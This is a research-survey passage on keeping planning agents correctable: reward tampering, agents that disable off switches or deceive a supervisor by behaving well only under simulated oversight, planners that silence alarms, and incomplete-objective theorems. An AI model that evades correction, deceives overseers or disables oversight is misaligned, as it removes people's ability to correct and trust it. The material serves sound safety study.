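Holtman's agent values the future by its present reward function, an idea that other researchers have analysed for learning agents. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, use a small grid in which an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The reward function mistakenly pays for rocks instead of diamonds. A user on the grid corrects it if the agent passes by, and the agent can also alter it by stepping on certain tiles. They work out what three kinds of agent would do:

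- A standard agent changes the function so that rocks and diamonds both pay, then collects both.
- An agent that values the future by its present function, but foresees that a correction would change its later behaviour, avoids the user and collects rocks.
- An agent that values the future by its present function and plans as if that function will also guide all its later actions has no reason to avoid the user. The user corrects it, and it collects diamonds.

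The second agent shows that keeping the reward function used for planning fixed isn't enough. The planner must also leave out how a correction would affect its own later choices, so Holtman deletes the arrows from the terminal's signals to the agent's actions.

The result for the third agent requires that rewards depend on the state of the world and not on which reward function is in force later, and that the reward function affect the world only through the agent's actions. If others can read the function, for instance, the agent may change the function to convince them that it will cooperate. Everitt and colleagues leave side effects and badly specified rewards to other work.

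Interruptions of single actions are the subject of Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*. (RL, or reinforcement learning, is learning from rewards by trial and error.) They study agents whose chosen action may differ from the one that takes place, because a supervisor overrides it or because the agent has damaged itself. One common method, Q-learning, estimates the value of action a in state s from the equation

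Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

This is the coffee robot's equation with discounting and values assigned to actions. Taking the maximum on the right means assuming that the best next action will be carried out. The equation doesn't include overrides, so its solution is the best policy for a world without them. Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning with a table of values converges to this policy however the supervisor intervenes, as long as it experiences every action in every state infinitely often.

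They compared four methods in three small environments. In the first, a supervisor may stop the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first disables an off switch. In the second, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its actions are random. In the third, the agent chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality, and can either complete the task or exploit a flaw in the reward function. Completing it earns a reward of 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw earns 1 and 3. If the agent chooses reality, the supervisor first simulates its policy. If the policy exploits the flaw, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent receives a penalty of 3.

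| Method | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky | Under simulated oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes | Chooses reality, tries to exploit the flaw everywhere, and has its task aborted |
| Virtual Sarsa, which assumes its own next choice will take place | No | Yes | As Q-learning |
| Empirical Sarsa, which learns from the next action that did take place | Yes | No | Stays in the simulation and exploits the flaw there |
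| Evolution strategies, which search for whatever policy earns most | Yes | No | Behaves well in the simulation and exploits the flaw in reality |

All 100 training runs in the third environment produced the policies in the last column. The methods that ignored overrides earned the least reward there, but Langlois and Everitt consider them arguably preferable because the supervisor could easily see their attempts to exploit the flaw. Evolution strategies earned the most reward by deceiving the supervisor.

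The whisky results show a drawback of this design. A method that ignores the supervisor's overrides also ignores the effects of drink, because both change the agent's actions after it has chosen them. A designer can avoid this by treating drunkenness as part of the environment and supervision as an override. But the designer must then classify every possible interference as one or the other in advance, and any that nobody has thought of will be left unclassified.

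*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) applies similar reasoning to people whom an agent might use as a means. In its example, a person stands on a short path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the water and takes the short path. The modified agent evaluates its plan as if the person were still standing there, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the longer path. It can still respond if the person moves away. The change removes the benefit of pushing the person but adds no penalty for knocking someone into the river while doing something else.

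### Leaving people out altogether

All these agents may have detailed models of people. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a more drastic restriction, the "behaviorist genie", which Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* defines as an AI that does not model minds in more detail than an approved class of models allows. "Genie" here means an AI that carries out limited tasks for its users. A behaviorist genie could know a great deal about materials and machines, but not enough psychology to manipulate its programmers. The restriction is also meant to make self-improvement harder and to prevent the AI from simulating people in such detail that the simulations could themselves suffer.

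Building such a planner would require a reliable way to detect every attempt to model a human or anything that people partly affect. This is a larger version of the proxy problem, because people affect nearly everything in a factory or a city. Arbital's article suggests that human monitors could approve each new subject, but they would struggle if the AI proposed one every second. The article also says that most of the work of making the AI accept correction would still be necessary. An unnamed commenter doubts that anyone would give up so much usefulness for safety, and adds that an AI that became dangerous only when it started thinking about people would have a deeper fault that would probably show up in some other way.

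Preventing manipulation is one reason to avoid giving an AI models of people. Kumar and Garrabrant's *Thoughts on Human Models* emphasises another, which is that people can then audit the AI's work independently. Suppose an AI designs a transit system for a new city and experts like the design. If the AI knows about transport but not about people, the experts' approval is good evidence that the design is good, because the AI didn't know what would please them. If it has a model of their judgement, the design may be good or may only look good to people like them. Similarly, a test score is less informative about a student who has studied past tests instead of the material.

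They also worry that a bug could cause a system that models people well to use that knowledge against them, because, as they put it, "Human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space." A system that knows nothing about people would probably fail in less targeted ways.

Kumar and Garrabrant do not regard these arguments as decisive. It is hard to specify useful tasks without referring to what people want, and a transit system is meant for people. Even abstract puzzles carry some information about whoever set them. Rohin Shah raised another objection in a debate with Garrabrant, *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021). Keeping people out of the model would rule out human oversight of the AI's reasoning, because an AI that has to satisfy human overseers is likely to learn about them. A designer may therefore have to choose between an AI that knows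 little about its overseers and one whose reasoning they can supervise closely.

Leaving people out of the planner's model would prevent it from composing a false status report to mislead the plant's operators, because it could not predict what they would believe. But the planner could still cut power to the alarm line, because that requires no knowledge of the people at the other end.

### What the planner cannot reason and what its plans can still do

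In Holtman's planning world, as in the chess engine's model, nothing implies that being stopped reduces reward, so the planner cannot reason that it should keep people from pressing the stop button. This holds however powerful the search is, which makes the design more robust than a locked door or a penalty that a clever agent might get around.

However, the indifferent planner would not give up one paperclip to disable the button or to keep it working. It will disable oversight if doing so happens to bring in one more paperclip. When several policies are equally good, Holtman's definition has the planner return one of them by a fixed rule, which need not have anything to do with the button.

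The result also covers only the channel that the designer has removed. Suppose the operators pull a fuse instead of pressing the button. An accurate learning system will predict that the motors stop when the fuse is out, and this prediction enters the planning world as an ordinary fact about motors. The planner then has a direct reason to protect the fuse. The attack on the car factory is similar because the modelled people bypass the terminal and target the machinery.

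Other failures require no incentive. Holtman lists errors in the learned predictions, which can lead the agent to damage a safeguard without the planner foreseeing it, and the random exploratory actions that some agents take to learn. Engineers can reduce these risks, but he says no technique provably reduces them to zero, so he recommends several independent safeguards.

The agent may also build a second machine to help with its task. The planner has no reason to give this machine a stop button, because in the planning world a button would take effort to install and would produce no paperclips. The limit on expected score might stop the agent before it finishes the second machine, since the score includes whatever the two could achieve together. If the limit takes effect only after the second machine has started, the agent stops but the second machine keeps running. Holtman describes the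 general problem of stopping such sub-agents as unsolved.

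## How plans come to have effects their model omits

The plant's dead alarm line is an unrepresented effect, a real consequence of an executed plan that the planning model cannot express. A model can also include the alarm line but predict its state wrongly. A third possibility is that a model may describe a step so loosely that its effects depend on how the executor decides to carry it out.

### Missing variables and wrong predictions

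*Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2021) describes a robot that has to push a box across a room as quickly as possible. Its model records where the robot is and whether it is pushing the box, which is enough to find the fastest route. If a rug lies on that route, the robot dirties it, because in the model a route over the rug is no worse than one over bare floor.

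*Planning with Unified Multimodal Models* (2025) describes a planner that predicts an image of each action's result and plans from those images. In one failure, the predicted image left out an object, so the planner kept moving other objects to the same place. The error was in the prediction, since the planner could represent objects and their positions.

Such errors can come from misjudging what an action does directly or how the world develops afterwards. *Outcome-Aware Agents* (2026) describes an experiment that separates the two. A planner simulates each candidate action, discards any whose predicted consequences break a safety rule, and picks the best remaining action. The experimenters then repeat the test but give the model the action's correct direct result, so it only has to predict what follows. Any remaining errors must come from the learned dynamics. In both versions the safety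 rule applies to predicted observations, so a rule about the alarm line would need a sensor on the line.

Some recent planners look for gaps in their own models. *Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning* (2026) presents a robot that adds hypotheses about missing objects, properties and effects to its model and acts to test them. The agent in *OPINE-World* (2026), which plays the ARC-AGI-3 games, proposes experiments to find the hidden cause when an action has conflicting effects on an object. Like Rodionov's executor, it drops a plan as soon as a prediction fails. These methods need a sign that something is wrong, such as an unreachable goal or a surprising observation. The high setting gives no such sign, because the output matches the prediction.

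### Steps that the executor fills in

Suppose a supply plan for the plant contains the step "secure transport". In the planning model, its only effect is that transport is available. That prediction is correct whether the executor hires a lorry or reserves the site's only van, which the technicians need for repairs to the alarm line.

*The Curious Case of Planning for Unreliable Agents* (Daneshi, Patra and colleagues, 2026) studies planning in which every symbolic action is a call to a language-model agent. In the demonstration, a PDDL planner plans a trip, and an agent built on Gemma4-31B makes each booking. The agent sees details that the planner does not, such as prices and flight routes. The researchers also told it the traveller's budget, which the PDDL model leaves out. If the planned item costs too much, the agent books a cheaper one of the same type.

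The planner doesn't control these choices. Listing every carrier, departure time and layover would make its model too large, and the agent has to query the booking service before it knows what is available. Some planning methods allow actions with several possible outcomes, but Daneshi and colleagues note that those methods do not directly represent an executor that can choose the outcome.

The paper sorts the resulting failures by how the system can recover. If the agent books nothing, for example because it hallucinates a booking, the system tries again. If it books a different item from the one in the plan, the system keeps the booking, updates the PDDL problem and replans the remaining steps. If the times clash, as when a taxi reaches the hotel at 7 p.m. for a 3 p.m. check-in, the system removes the last booking and replans. The paper shows that this can work but gives no success rates.

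Daneshi and colleagues check for scheduling conflicts and departures from the plan, but reserving the technicians' van would cause neither. The language model that updates the PDDL problem after each booking would record that transport is available, but it would have no predicate for recording that the technicians need the van.

An executor that can only hire lorries from one supplier might not affect the alarm line under any plan. If the company replaces it with an agent that can reserve anything on the site, causal confinement may fail even though the planner, the model and the plans are unchanged.

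### Goals that leave things out

A planner can also cause harm that its model predicts, if the goal doesn't rule it out. Klassen and colleagues list six ways in which people come to write incomplete goals:

1. The model is accurate, but the person doesn't realise that a side effect is possible. Someone who sends a robot across a room may not think of the vase in its way.
2. The person understands the world and the model but not how they correspond, for example how small an object must be to count as "small".
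3. The person doesn't know which facts the model can express, and so cannot state the whole goal.
4. The model has no vocabulary for the side effect.
5. The model wrongly rules the side effect out, and the person relies on it.
6. The person expects the planner to fill in the goal with common sense, as another human would.

An engineer who writes both the model and the goal has to think about how they fit. Several of these mistakes become more likely with a learned model, because the person who sets the goal may know little about the model's vocabulary.

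In *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022) tested planners on incomplete goals. In their main example, a robot truck leaks oil on every grid cell it touches, and animals can't cross the oil. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to wash its hands in a fountain. The truck can clean up to three cells, but its goal is only to reach a factory.

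The researchers compared ordinary planning with three algorithms. One minimises the number of facts that the truck changes without being told to. Another tries to preserve the particular routes that the animals might follow. A third tries to keep the animals' goals reachable, whatever the route.

Each algorithm adds checks to the planning problem. To minimise changes, the planner must check every fact after the truck reaches the factory and add a one-point penalty for each that has changed. To preserve the animals' goals, it must find a route for each animal from the state the truck leaves behind, and add a one-point penalty for each goal it gives up on. The complete plan with the lowest total penalty then has the fewest side effects of the chosen kind.

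| What the truck's planner minimises | Facts changed | Animal routes blocked (of 3) | Animal goals blocked (of 3) | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond reaching the factory | 17 | 3 | 3 | 0.5 s |
| Facts changed | 13 | 3 | 3 | 21.0 s |
| Animal routes blocked | not reported | 1 | not reported | 7.1 s |
| Animal goals blocked | not reported | not reported | 1 | 38.6 s |

Changing fewer facts did not help the animals. In one of the other eleven problems, where robots paint floor tiles, the plan with the fewest changes blocked another agent's goal that the ordinary plan had left reachable. The algorithm that protects goals kept them all reachable in those eleven problems.

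These results depend on the model including the oil. Without the facts about oil, the animals in the model could go anywhere after the truck has passed, so the direct route to the factory would block none of their goals. The goal-preserving algorithm would accept that route, but in reality the truck would block all three goals.

### Classifying side effects and learning to avoid them

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) classifies undesirable side effects by seven properties. The last column applies this scheme to the plant.

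| Property | Possible values | The dead alarm line |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Mild to safety-critical | Safety-critical |
| Reversibility | Reversible or irreversible | Reversible, if someone repairs it |
| Avoidability | Avoidable or unavoidable | Avoidable, by using the low setting |
| Frequency | Common or rare | Common |
| Stochasticity | Deterministic or probabilistic | Deterministic |
| Observability | Full, partial or none | None, for the planner |
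| Exclusivity | Prevents the task or does not | Does not prevent it |

Side effects that stop a system from doing its task are relatively easy to find, but those that don't interfere with the task are typically hard to identify at the design stage. The survey's example is a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida that ran over animal faeces and continued its cleaning cycle, smearing them around the house. According to the survey, the methods it covers generally target side effects that matter but are not safety-critical, which would exclude the alarm line.

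One such method learns from users' feedback. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022) tested it in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, using the box-pushing robot in five simulated rooms of 15 by 15 cells. Pushing the box over one kind of surface incurred a penalty of 10, and over another, 5. The robot's initial model omitted these penalties. The robot queried a simulated user about randomly chosen actions, trained a model to predict the penalties elsewhere, and planned again, allowing a somewhat longer route if necessary. The researchers allowed up to 7,000 queries and averaged the results over 100 trials. About 500 queries were enough to reduce penalties substantially if the user either gave the exact penalty or rejected every harmful action.

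The researchers then removed the surface type from the robot's description of its state, since the robot doesn't need it to push a box. The robot became worse at learning to avoid the penalties, because the remaining feature recorded only whether it was pushing the box, and the same description only sometimes came with a penalty. If a quarter of the pushes in the training data cross a surface with a penalty of 10, the best prediction is 2.5 for every push, which gives the robot no reason to prefer bare floor. More feedback would only make this estimate more precise.

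People can instead change the room. In Saisubramanian and Zilberstein's work, a user watches some of the robot's routes and chooses among 24 modifications, such as moving a vase or laying a protective sheet over the rug. In simulation, watching at most five routes was enough to choose a modification that prevented the damage and left the robot's route unchanged. The sheet doesn't alter the route because the rug isn't in the robot's model. In a survey with 180 valid responses, 74% of participants were willing to lay such a sheet, and 64% of those would pay $10 for it.

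Giving the alarm line its own power supply would modify the plant in a similar way. But someone must first notice that the high setting cuts the power, and the method assumes that side effects people discover by watching are not dangerous.

### Asking which features may change

A planner could also ask for permission before it acts. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, divide the features of an environment into those the planner may change, those it must not change, and those it is unsure about. Until the user answers, the planner treats the features it is unsure about as ones it must not change.

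Asking the user about every feature would be tedious, so the planner first finds the ones that could matter. In the paper's example, a robot has to turn off a switch on the far side of an office. The quickest route crosses a clean carpet, and others involve moving one of two boxes or opening a door. A third box and another door are irrelevant because the best plan would never touch them, whatever the user permits.

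The planner then asks one question about a limited number of these features. It chooses the question with the smallest maximum regret, which is the most that the planner could lose by not having asked a better question. Suppose that a route the user has already approved takes 10 minutes, a route over the carpet takes 4, and a route that involves moving a box takes 7, and that the planner may ask about only one feature. If it asks about the carpet, it loses at most 3 minutes, which happens when the user forbids crossing the carpet but would have let the planner move the box. If it asks about the box, it loses at most 6, which happens when the user forbids moving the box but would have let the planner cross the carpet, so it should ask about the carpet.

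Zhang and colleagues ran 1,500 trials on 6-by-6 grids with ten randomly placed carpets. Their algorithm found questions as good as those from an exhaustive search, in much less time. Its advantage over a simpler method was largest when all ten carpets were relevant and the robot could ask about only four. In a sequel, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, they looked for ways to find a safe plan, or prove that none exists, with as few questions as possible.

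The 2018 method assumes that the planner has the complete MDP and is uncertain only about what the user permits. If the model omits the alarm line, the planner cannot ask whether it may cut the line's power, and it would conclude that the high setting changes nothing it needs to ask about.

### Penalties for having an impact

An impact penalty discourages side effects in general, so the designer doesn't have to list them. At each step, the planner receives

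task reward − β · d(s′, b)

where s′ is the state after the action, b is the baseline state for comparison, d measures how far s′ departs from b, and β sets the weight of the penalty.

A simple choice of d is the difficulty of getting back to the baseline. But once an agent has broken one vase, it can't return to a state with all the vases intact, so it already pays the maximum penalty and could break a hundred more at no extra cost. Krakovna and colleagues therefore proposed relative reachability, which counts how many states have become harder to reach:

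d(s′, b) = average over all states x of max( R(b, x) − R(s′, x), 0 )

R(s, x) measures how easily the agent can get from s to x, on a scale from 0 (impossible) to 1. Each additional broken vase puts more states out of reach and raises the penalty.

Attainable utility preservation considers a set of other goals that the agent might have had, and penalises changes in how well it could pursue them:

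d(s′, b) = average over reward functions j of | V_j(b) − V_j(s′) |

where V_j(s) is the most reward that the agent could obtain from state s if j were its reward function. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, applied this to large environments based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells evolve by simple rules. With just one randomly generated reward function, the agent completed its task and avoided many side effects.

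For the plant, suppose a run lasts an hour and no plan can restore the alarm line's power. In the original planning model, the plant is in the same state after either setting, so d is 0 for both and the planner still picks the high setting, however large β is.

If the model also includes the alarm line and the overloaded circuit, it has two states, "line on" and "line off". The planner can reach both states from "line on", but once the line is off, it can reach only "line off". The relative reachability penalty for the high setting is therefore (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5, and its score is 12 − 0.5β. The low setting still scores 10, so the planner prefers it if β is above 4. If the model includes the line but not the overloaded circuit, the penalty is 0 again and the planner chooses the high setting.

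Any penalty calculated from the planning model, like a proof inside it, cannot distinguish two real situations that differ only in something the model omits. This applies to attainable utility too, because the planner calculates the value of every alternative goal from the model's descriptions. Saisubramanian and colleagues note that both reachability and attainable utility assume that the agent's representation of the state is good enough to calculate the deviations.

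A penalty may still prevent some unrepresented effects by luck. A plan that moves less furniture will probably also frighten the cat less, even if the cat isn't in the model. But as in the floor-tile problem, limiting one kind of change can make another kind of harm more likely, so a penalty shouldn't be relied on to protect an alarm line.

### Richer vocabularies

Klassen and colleagues suggest that a general-purpose model learned from data might have a vocabulary large enough to include things the person who set the goal never thought of, such as vases, oil and alarm lines. The planner could then use the model to look for side effects and avoid them, or at least ask about them.

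For this to work, the learning algorithm must find a vocabulary that can describe possible side effects as well as the goals people are likely to state. Klassen and colleagues therefore call for more work on learning effects of actions beyond those needed for a particular objective. The predictions must also be correct, as the alarm-line calculation shows, and the planner must consider the effect when comparing plans. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of risks from learned models, notes that planning can fail even with accurate physical predictions if the objective omits something important.

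A larger vocabulary also makes planning slower. Klassen and colleagues added two irrelevant duplicates of every object to one of their warehouse problems. Minimising the number of changed facts then took about 213 seconds instead of 8. They attribute much of the increase to a naive way of expanding the problem before planning, which better software might avoid.

People can sometimes make up for a missing variable without adding it to the model. Klassen and colleagues cite an earlier method in which the planner offers several different plans and the user picks one. An operator who knows about the overloaded circuit could choose the low setting, even though neither plan mentions the alarm line. But a plant that replans every few minutes may not have enough operators to read the plans.

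## When unmodelled effects are selected and when they are accidents

In the alarm-line example, the planner picks the high setting because it produces more, whichever setting happens to cut the line. One case like this can't show whether plans that score well are more dangerous to oversight than plans that score badly. For that, one has to compare two rates. Let s(π) be the model score of plan π, and let h(π) be 1 if the plan disables the alarm when an executor carries it out, and 0 if it doesn't. For a plan drawn at random from the candidates and a score threshold t, the question is whether

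P( h = 1 | s ≥ t ) > P( h = 1 )

If so, the dead alarm is a selected effect, meaning that it is more common among high-scoring plans than among all the candidates. If the two rates are equal, it is an accidental effect. By Bayes' theorem, the inequality holds exactly when harmful plans are more likely than harmless ones to reach the threshold:

P( s ≥ t | h = 1 ) > P( s ≥ t | h = 0 )

The planner calculates s from its model, while h is a fact about the plant. Both depend on the plan, so they can be correlated even if the model has no variable for the alarm. Even strong representational confinement does not prevent this, because it only rules out the model's variables carrying information about the alarm when the plan is held fixed, and s and h are correlated across different plans.

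### A thousand plans

Suppose a planner compares 1,000 plans, 50 of which are harmful because they disable the alarm. The harmless plans' scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the harmful plans' scores follow the same distribution, harmful plans make up about 5% of the plans above any threshold. Now suppose the harmful plans score one standard deviation higher on average, with the same spread.

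| Plans scoring above | Expected harmless plans | Expected harmful plans | Harmful share |
|---|---|---|---|
| (all plans) | 950 | 50 | 5% |
| 1 | 151 | 25 | 14% |
| 2 | 21.6 | 7.9 | 27% |
| 3 | 1.28 | 1.14 | 47% |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 69% |

A harmless plan has a 0.135% chance of scoring above 3, which gives 1.28 such plans on average among 950. A harmful plan has a 2.28% chance, because it only has to be two standard deviations above its own average to score above 3. That gives 1.14 such plans on average among 50. The planner uses only the best plan, which disables the alarm about half the time.

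The correlation between harm and score behind these figures is a modest 0.21, so harm accounts for less than 5% of the variation in scores. An engineer who looked at a random sample of plans could easily miss it. But the odds that a plan with score s is harmful are (50/950) · e^(s − 1/2), so each extra point multiplies them by about 2.7. A more powerful search therefore finds plans with higher scores, which are more likely to be harmful, even though nothing in the search refers to harm.

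The share of high-scoring plans that are harmful depends on the spread of scores as well as the averages. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a positive correlation between two quantities in a reference distribution does not establish that maximising one will maximise the other. If the harmful plans average 1 but have half the spread, a score of 3 is four standard deviations above their mean, and only about one in 800 plans above 3 is harmful. If they average 0 but have one and a half times the spread, the harmful share above 3 is 47% again, even though score and harm are uncorrelated. An engineer should therefore count the harmful plans among the highest scorers rather than rely on the overall correlation.

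### Where a correlation can come from

An unmodelled effect can be selected when output and oversight compete for the same limited resource, such as power, bandwidth, floor space or staff time. If the machinery and the alarm line draw on one circuit, plans that produce more tend to use more power and more often leave too little for the alarm. A planner that scores plans higher for higher output will tend to favour such plans even if its model leaves out the alarm.

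Oversight may also lower a quantity that the model does contain. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) imagine a coding agent that maintains an electricity grid's software and is rewarded for reducing outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns that occur when sensor readings cross a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. This reduces the number of outages but raises the risk of a catastrophic blackout.

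Their agent has a model of how the grid works, but a planner with a much poorer model could make a similar choice. Suppose the planner's model of the plant includes the expected number of stoppages under each setting, estimated by an engineer from past records. The high setting cuts the alarm line, so operators stop the plant less often and the records show fewer stoppages. The planner then prefers the high setting for its apparent reliability. A planner that treats stoppages as disturbances to withstand would have the same preference. If the setting alone determines whether the line works, this model is compatible with strong representational confinement, because the state of the line is constant under each plan. If the line also fails at random, stoppages carry information about its state even under a fixed plan, and the strong version would rule the model out.

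A third source is selection by real results, which can operate even if the model scores are unrelated to harm. Suppose a company starts with the same 1,000 plans, uses all of them across its many sites, and reviews them every month. A plan that leaves the alarm working has a 60% chance of surviving each review, because operators sometimes respond to an alarm by stopping production. A plan that disables the alarm has a 90% chance. After eight reviews, about 16 of the 950 harmless plans and about 22 of the 50 harmful ones remain, raising the harmful share from 5% to 57%. This can happen without anyone at the company knowing that the alarms are disabled. The same thing can happen if the company adjusts its plans towards whatever worked best, or trains a new planner on the survivors.

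### A theorem about incomplete objectives

The best-known formal result on shared constraints is in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021), which describes the world by L attributes that people care about, such as output, safety and comfort. More of each attribute is always better for people. A state s is feasible if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is a continuous function that strictly increases in every attribute. Each attribute i has a lowest possible value bᵢ.

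People give a robot an objective, the proxy utility, that mentions only J of the L attributes, where J is less than L. The robot moves the world through feasible states, and its proxy utility approaches the highest value that any feasible state allows. Their Theorem 1 states:

*If the proxy utility is continuous and strictly increasing in the attributes it mentions, and the state of the world converges to some s\*, then every unmentioned attribute is at its lowest possible value in s\*.*

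The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose that some unmentioned attribute k is above its minimum in s\*.
2. Lower it by a small amount that keeps it above the minimum. Since C strictly increases in every attribute, C is now below zero, and the constraint has some slack.
3. Since C is continuous, one can use the slack to raise a mentioned attribute j slightly and still have a feasible state.
4. The new state has a higher proxy utility than s\*, because j has gone up and the proxy ignores k.
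5. But the proxy utility converges to the highest feasible value, so no feasible state can beat s\*. This is a contradiction.

Their example is a system that recommends content. The designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but the system's objective includes only the first two. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100, and no attribute can fall below 0. Suppose that revenue and engagement start at 1, and diversity and well-being start at 7. The total value to the designers is then 16. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, its objective rises throughout. The total value first rises to 20, when all four attributes equal 5, then falls to 14.1, when revenue and engagement are both about 7.07 and the other two are at 0.

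Theorem 1 does not establish that the end state is bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say it may not even be suboptimal, since the lowest possible value of an attribute could be tolerable. Their Theorem 2 gives conditions under which the value to people eventually falls below any given level. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to an impossible or undesirable state, and at least one unmentioned attribute must be able to fall far enough. Diminishing returns from each attribute tend to satisfy the first condition.

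### From an incomplete objective to an incomplete model

Theorem 1 concerns a robot with an incomplete objective that moves through states feasible under the true constraint C, which includes the attributes the objective doesn't mention. If the alarm is one of those attributes, the theorem seems to imply that an optimised plant will have no alarm, because the robot can, in effect, find out that switching it off releases power. This does not extend to a planner whose model contains no alarm, since that planner cannot find the trade-off.

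Whether this planner leaves enough power for the alarm depends on how the model's writer described the power supply. Suppose the circuit delivers 100 kilowatts and the alarm equipment needs 20. If the writer measured the power left over for machinery, the model's limit is 80, and every plan leaves enough for the alarm. If the writer copied the circuit's rating from its label, the limit is 100, and the best plan uses all of it.

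The second case leads to the theorem's conclusion without any representation of the alarm. Write s_J for the mentioned attributes and s_K for the unmentioned ones, with b_K as their minimum values. Suppose the model allows any s_J for which C(s_J, b_K) ≤ 0, as though everything unmentioned were already at its minimum. The best choice, s_J\*, uses up the whole allowance, so C(s_J\*, b_K) = 0. If the executor achieves s_J\*, then every unmentioned attribute must be at its minimum, because any higher value would make C greater than zero, which is impossible.

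This argument needs two assumptions that do not follow from the incompleteness of the model. The model must treat the resources that oversight uses as available to the plan, and the executed plan must deliver what the model predicts. If a breaker gives the alarm priority, a plan that calls for 100 kilowatts will get only 80, so its output will be lower than predicted but the alarm will keep working. The theorem's assumption about C may also fail. An alarm with a separate power supply does not compete with the machinery for power, so C need not increase when the alarm has more power.

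Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest a remedy similar to the model with the 80-kilowatt limit. The robot must hold every unmentioned attribute at its starting value, and the proxy is the true utility with those attributes fixed, so every gain in the proxy is a real gain. They admit this is hard to arrange on purpose, because the unmentioned attributes are presumably numerous and unknown. A model based on measured spare capacity achieves this for one resource, but only until somebody updates the figure.

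Their other remedy is to let people revise the objective at regular intervals. The guarantee they prove requires the robot to waste no resources and to change the world slowly relative to how quickly people react. It also requires people to remain able to revise the objective, which is difficult if the plan has silenced the warnings that would prompt them to.

### Objectives that are nearly right

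An objective can be wrong in ways other than leaving out an attribute. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to objectives that pass a test of similarity to human values. It calls such an objective catastrophic if optimising it hard enough, by any method, reduces the value to people to its minimum.

In their simplest setting, the world has a finite number of states. If people regard no state as perfect, a catastrophic objective can pass the test when the test allows an error about even one state. Their example is a railway junction with two trains and two switches. People value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where the last causes a crash. An objective with the same first three values but a value of 1 for the crash is right about three-quarters of the states, and an optimiser will choose the crash. In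 a continuous world, they prove that some catastrophic objective will pass however strict the test is, as long as the test allows some error. They construct such an objective by adding a very narrow spike at the state people like least.

They also consider objectives that include every attribute people care about but trade them off at different rates than people do. This responds to Neth's criticism that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's work covers too few kinds of proxy. For example, if a kitchen's limits allow a restaurant's AI to sacrifice all customer satisfaction for more meals, some objective that rewards both will lead it to do so. In general, optimisation can push the value to people down to a level η if and only if there is a state worth at most η to them from which no attribute can improve without another getting worse.

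Listing the alarm in the objective is therefore not enough if the planner can sacrifice the alarm for little loss in score. However, Cross and colleagues stress that they prove only that catastrophic objectives exist, not that training is likely to produce one. Estimating that likelihood would require a probability distribution over the objectives that training might produce. The spike is not a natural mistake, and they expect the most natural objectives that pass a strict test to be well aligned. Answering the question about the 1,000 plans also requires a distribution, because one high-scoring harmful plan could exist whichever answer is correct.

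They recommend research on designs that optimise less strongly, such as quantilizers, which pick at random from the top fraction of options instead of always taking the best. A quantilizer picking from the top 100 of the 1,000 plans would disable the alarm 18% of the time, compared with about half the time for the ordinary planner. If the scores were unrelated to harm, both would disable it 5% of the time, so weaker optimisation would not help.

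### Circuits selected by their measured performance

The clearest evidence that selection by real results can favour unrepresented effects comes from electronics. In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson (1996) used a genetic algorithm to design a circuit that distinguishes a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. A genetic algorithm tests a population of candidate designs, then combines and randomly alters the better ones to produce the next generation. Each of Thompson's candidates was a string of 1,800 bits that configured 100 logic cells in the corner of a reprogrammable chip.

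The task looked nearly impossible because the circuit had no clock or external components, and each cell reacts in a few nanoseconds, about 100,000 times faster than the tones. A computer loaded each string onto the real chip, played it ten bursts of sound, and scored the string by the difference in average output voltage between the two tones. With 50 candidates per generation and five seconds per test, the experiment took two to three weeks. By about generation 4,100, the best circuit's output looked perfect on an oscilloscope.

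Thompson then fixed the outputs of as many cells as he could without harming performance, and found that only 32 cells mattered. Some of these had no connecting path to the circuit's output. One cell's output was not connected to anything, yet fixing its value severely degraded the circuit. Thompson thought the cells were probably interacting with their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling. The bit strings described only connections and logic functions, but the scores came from the real chip, so the algorithm kept circuits that benefited from these effects.

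In *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, Bird and Layzell report a case in which the unrepresented influence came from outside the device. A genetic algorithm connected ten transistors through programmable switches and was supposed to produce a 25 kHz oscillator. Half of the 20 runs succeeded. The scoring rule also gave credit for a strong output signal, even if it was only noise, because evolution made no progress otherwise. Some of the high-scoring circuits did not oscillate stably. They had apparently amplified radio signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory, with the tracks on the circuit board serving as an aerial.

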